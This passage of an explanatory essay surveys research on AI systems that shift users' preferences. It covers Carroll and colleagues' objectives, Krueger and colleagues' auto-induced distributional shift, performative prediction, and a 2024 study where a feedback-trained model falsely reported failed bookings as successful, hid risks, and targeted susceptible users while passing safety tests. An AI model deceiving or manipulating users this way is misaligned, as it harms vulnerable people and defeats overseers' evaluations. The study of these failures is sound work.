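| ParetoUD | All the preferences he could come to have | Leave him alone | Often permits only inaction |

ParetoUD, the paper's own proposal, allows a policy only if it scores at least as high as inaction under every reward function the person has or could come to have. It then selects a Pareto-optimal policy from those allowed. In Bob's case it allows only inaction, because the original Bob objects to any influence.

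Carroll and colleagues compare the real-time objective to recommender systems that maximise clicks over time, and the final objective to RLHF, in which people judge an answer after reading it. An answer can then score well by persuading the reader that it is good, even if the reader would have objected to it beforehand.

Judging by initial preferences doesn't protect Bob if he already believes in conspiracy theories when the system starts. The system keeps showing him conspiracy theories, and if he recovers by chance, it tries to convert him back. Judging by initial preferences can also lead the system to change the person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate being one. A system that serves his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps encouraging him, even though he values each step at −10.

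The numbers alone can't determine which objective is right. Carroll and colleagues describe an AI trainer that can nudge a tired woman, Diana, to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge while tired but endorses it once she has more energy. The numbers are the same as in Bob's case, yet many people would approve of nudging Diana and disapprove of converting Bob, and a rule based only on the numbers can't produce both verdicts.

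This also weakens the case for a single function u(a, c). Even if c includes the person's state of mind, that state can change during a step, so someone must decide whether to evaluate the step by the state before or after the change. The most direct reading uses the state at the time of the action, which gives the real-time objective, under which the optimiser turns Bob into a believer. Carroll and colleagues prove that a single reward function can represent any of their objectives if it takes the whole history as input, but somebody must first choose the objective and thereby decide which influence is acceptable.

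### Learners that change their own data

A system can influence people without explicitly planning to. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study a recommender system scored on how accurately it predicts users' clicks. Its accuracy can improve because it learns to predict existing users better, or because its recommendations make users more predictable. They use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs.

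Such a change isn't always bad. A collision warning system changes the data on collisions by preventing them, as intended. Krueger and colleagues are concerned with cases where the developer didn't intend the algorithm to improve its score by causing such a change. They distinguish between whether an incentive exists and whether the learning algorithm can discover it. A developer may see no harmful influence for years, then change the training method and make an existing incentive discoverable.

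They designed simple tests to show when this happens. In one, an agent repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point but raises the next step's reward by one point. The developer instructs the agent to maximise only its immediate reward, so it should always defect. Cooperation stands for any sacrifice of present performance to bring about a situation that offers more reward.

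Ordinary training almost always produced the intended behaviour, but the agents often cooperated when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. An agent that has cooperated tends to start the next step in a better position, so it scores higher and the method copies it. Q-learning, another common method, also failed in three of five runs, with agents cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time. It had no population of learners, but each agent's current choice tended to match its previous one, so Q-learning credited current cooperation with rewards that came from earlier cooperation.

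Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who disliked the articles they saw became less likely to return. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but users' interests also drifted faster and further. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically dominated the audience. The additional drift appeared only above 60% accuracy. Below that, population-based training caused less drift than ordinary training, so a test on a weak system could have missed the problem.

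In the simulation, recommendations change users by assumption, so it provides no evidence about how much they do so in reality. It shows only that changing the training method can increase the effect on users while the performance measure stays the same.

Prediction alone can create a similar feedback loop. Krueger and colleagues mention a medical model that predicted a lower risk from pneumonia for patients with asthma, because doctors had treated them more aggressively. If doctors relied on this prediction and treated such patients less aggressively, the patients' risk would rise.

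*Performative Prediction* (2020), by Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues, analyses repeatedly retraining a model on data that the model has influenced. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data that result from deploying it leaves it unchanged. Repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex and the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. A stable model may not have the lowest loss after deployment, because retraining treats the latest data as fixed.

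Suppose the hospital forecasts the share of night-line callers who will be in an emergency, and the ambulance service refers more emergencies to the line when the forecast is high. Let the actual share be 0.1 + 0.5f, where f is the forecast. A forecast of 10% produces an actual share of 15%, and a forecast of 15% produces 17.5%. If the hospital keeps using the latest actual share as its next forecast, both converge on 20%. If each extra point in the forecast added more than one point to the actual share, updating would move the forecast away from any value at which the two matched.

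A forecast of 20% is correct, and its mean squared error for individual callers is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. A forecast of zero reduces the actual share to 10% and the error to 0.1. The zero forecast is false, but it has the lowest error because it makes the callers easier to predict. Retraining that doesn't account for the forecast's influence would settle on 20%, while an optimiser that accounted for it would choose zero.

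### Training on users' approval

Language models that learn from their users' ratings have a similar opportunity. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They generated 128,000 opening situations across four settings: therapy-style conversations, booking assistance, advice about risky actions, and political questions. Language models played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, to make the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations more likely and the lowest-rated sixteenth less likely.

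Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking setting, the booking tool always failed, but the user couldn't see the failure and tended to give a low rating if the assistant mentioned it. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to question whether the user should travel at all. In the advice setting, it learned to leave out the risks of harmful actions, because simulated users who took those actions had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards. Larger Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also developed problematic behaviour.

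In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues mixed susceptible users with users who gave high ratings only to appropriate replies. The susceptible users' profiles described them as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while treating nearly everyone else appropriately.

The model still targeted susceptible users when their profiles no longer called them gullible. In a follow-up experiment, half the users were susceptible, and the profiles differed only in that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than when the profile called them gullible. In another version, the model began with identical information about both groups, so it had to identify susceptible users from the conversation. It behaved harmfully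 in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the others. The model therefore misclassified some users who would have rated good advice highly, and gave them harmful advice.

These models successfully used context to give different users the replies they rated highly. But the ratings were a poor measure of what was good for the susceptible users, and access to the context let the models exploit this without losing the approval of everyone else. If a model had to give everyone the same reply, flattering 2% of users would have lowered its ratings from the other 98%.

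Most of this evidence concerns optimisers exploiting a context rather than changing it. Williams and colleagues call the behaviour "feedback gaming" because the model exploits faults in users' ratings without necessarily changing their lasting preferences. *A Model of Goodhart's Law* uses "tampering" only for cases in which an agent itself changes the causal relation between proxy and goal. The advice setting is closer to tampering, because the assistant influences what users do and their later experience affects their ratings.

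Standard tests were poor at detecting the problem. When only 2% of users were susceptible, training had no visible effect on the model's scores in tests of flattery and toxic language. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data improved the scores on those tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. A developer who relied on the tests could have concluded that the safety examples had worked.

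Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking setting the assistant stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead discouraged users from booking. The filter missed many of these conversations, although its instructions included a warning that users couldn't see the failed tool calls.

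Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the settings are unrealistic and that they didn't test with real users. The experiments show that this kind of training can produce targeted harm, but not how often it does so in commercial systems. They also used conversations of only one or two turns. When they tried training over as many as ten turns, the training was unstable and harm didn't noticeably increase, which they attribute to their training method.

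A commercial example came in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o days after releasing it because it had made the model excessively flattering and agreeable. OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The update had looked good in trials with a small number of users. The episode supports the concern about training on users' approval, but it isn't evidence that the model targeted susceptible people or changed anyone's lasting preferences.

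### Replies and their costs

Developers could fix the context before the system acts. For the health assistant, they could score future calls using the mix of callers expected without its influence. In the two-call example, suppose that mix contains 10% emergencies and the emergency values are ten times as large. The second call then counts for 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 19 whatever the first reply was, and F beats S by 29 to 25. But because the assistant now gains nothing by changing how many emergencies occur, it also gains nothing by preventing them. A slightly less convenient reply today that would keep someone out of hospital next week gets a lower score, because the benefit isn't counted.

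Holding a person's preferences fixed has a similar drawback, because it excludes changes the person might welcome. Periodic updates don't necessarily solve this. Once Bob believes in conspiracy theories, asking him again only confirms that he wants more of them.

Developers could instead let the context change but try to remove the optimiser's incentive to influence it. Krueger and colleagues tested context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so another learner benefits from any change it makes. In the simple tests, swapping reduced unwanted cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training, except in some runs with few learners and frequent replacement, where cooperation reached 20%. Swapping didn't work well in the news simulation. Developers would also find it hard to rotate a commercial assistant between separate groups of users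 if people expect it to remember them.

A shorter planning horizon prevents some influence, since a system that considers only one step can't plan for later ones. But it encourages influence that raises reward immediately. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which raises clicks today but reduces users' trust later, and note that avoiding it was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. They also prove that a longer horizon can encourage influence, using a simple case with two possible reward functions and one irreversible change. If the change leads to a higher long-run average reward than any policy that avoids it, a system maximising real-time reward over a long enough horizon will make the change.

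The developer could also subtract a constant from every emergency score, so that emergencies no longer score higher than routine calls. With the larger values, subtracting 90 makes the best reply worth 10 in both contexts. But if the assistant still misses one emergency in ten, its average in emergencies becomes 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−290) = −20. Its total score then rises by 20 points for each emergency caller it drives away, or by 30 if a routine caller takes their place. Subtracting 60 would make the averages in the two contexts equal at that error rate, but the developer would have to recalculate the constant whenever the assistant's accuracy changed.

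Judging influence by preferences people would endorse comes closer to what most people probably want. This standard can allow a nudge to exercise and rule out a conversion to conspiracy theories, even though the scores are identical. But someone still has to decide which preferences count as endorsed. Asking people afterwards favours successful persuasion, while asking beforehand favours whatever they already believe. Another option is to use what they would want if fully informed and calm, but Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone can reach such a state or that developers could reliably infer what people would want in it. They suggest letting people express preferences about how their own preferences change. Bob could then object to becoming a believer even if he would be glad of it afterwards.

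Finally, developers can limit how far the system adapts to each person, either by not training on individual users' ratings or by hiding personal profiles from the model. Williams and colleagues point out that paid annotators are harder to target, because the model usually has no information about who will judge its reply. Hiding profiles offers less protection in a long conversation, as the experiment with identical starting information showed. It would also remove context that a good assistant needs, such as whether a caller is a pharmacist or a frightened parent.

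A KL penalty averaged over users is a weak limit on targeting. If the reference policy encourages a susceptible user's harmful wish 1% of the time and the new policy always does so, the KL divergence for that user is log 100, or about 4.6 nats. If only 2% of users are susceptible and nothing changes for the others, the average is about 0.09 nats. A limit for each user would be stricter, but it would also restrict useful adaptation.

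ParetoUD sets a stricter limit, but it would often prevent an educational or therapeutic system from doing its job, which is partly to change people. It also requires estimating what would happen if the system did nothing, which is difficult once millions of people use the system. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no useful action meets the condition, developers should reconsider whether to build the system.

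A reasonable compromise is to train the health assistant on the quality of each reply, with no reward for the number or mix of later calls. The hospital would have to monitor the assistant's longer-term effects separately, for instance by comparing emergency rates with those at a similar hospital that has no assistant. It would also need to follow up people who stop calling, because a fall in emergency calls could mean fewer people are falling ill or that the sickest callers have given up on the line.
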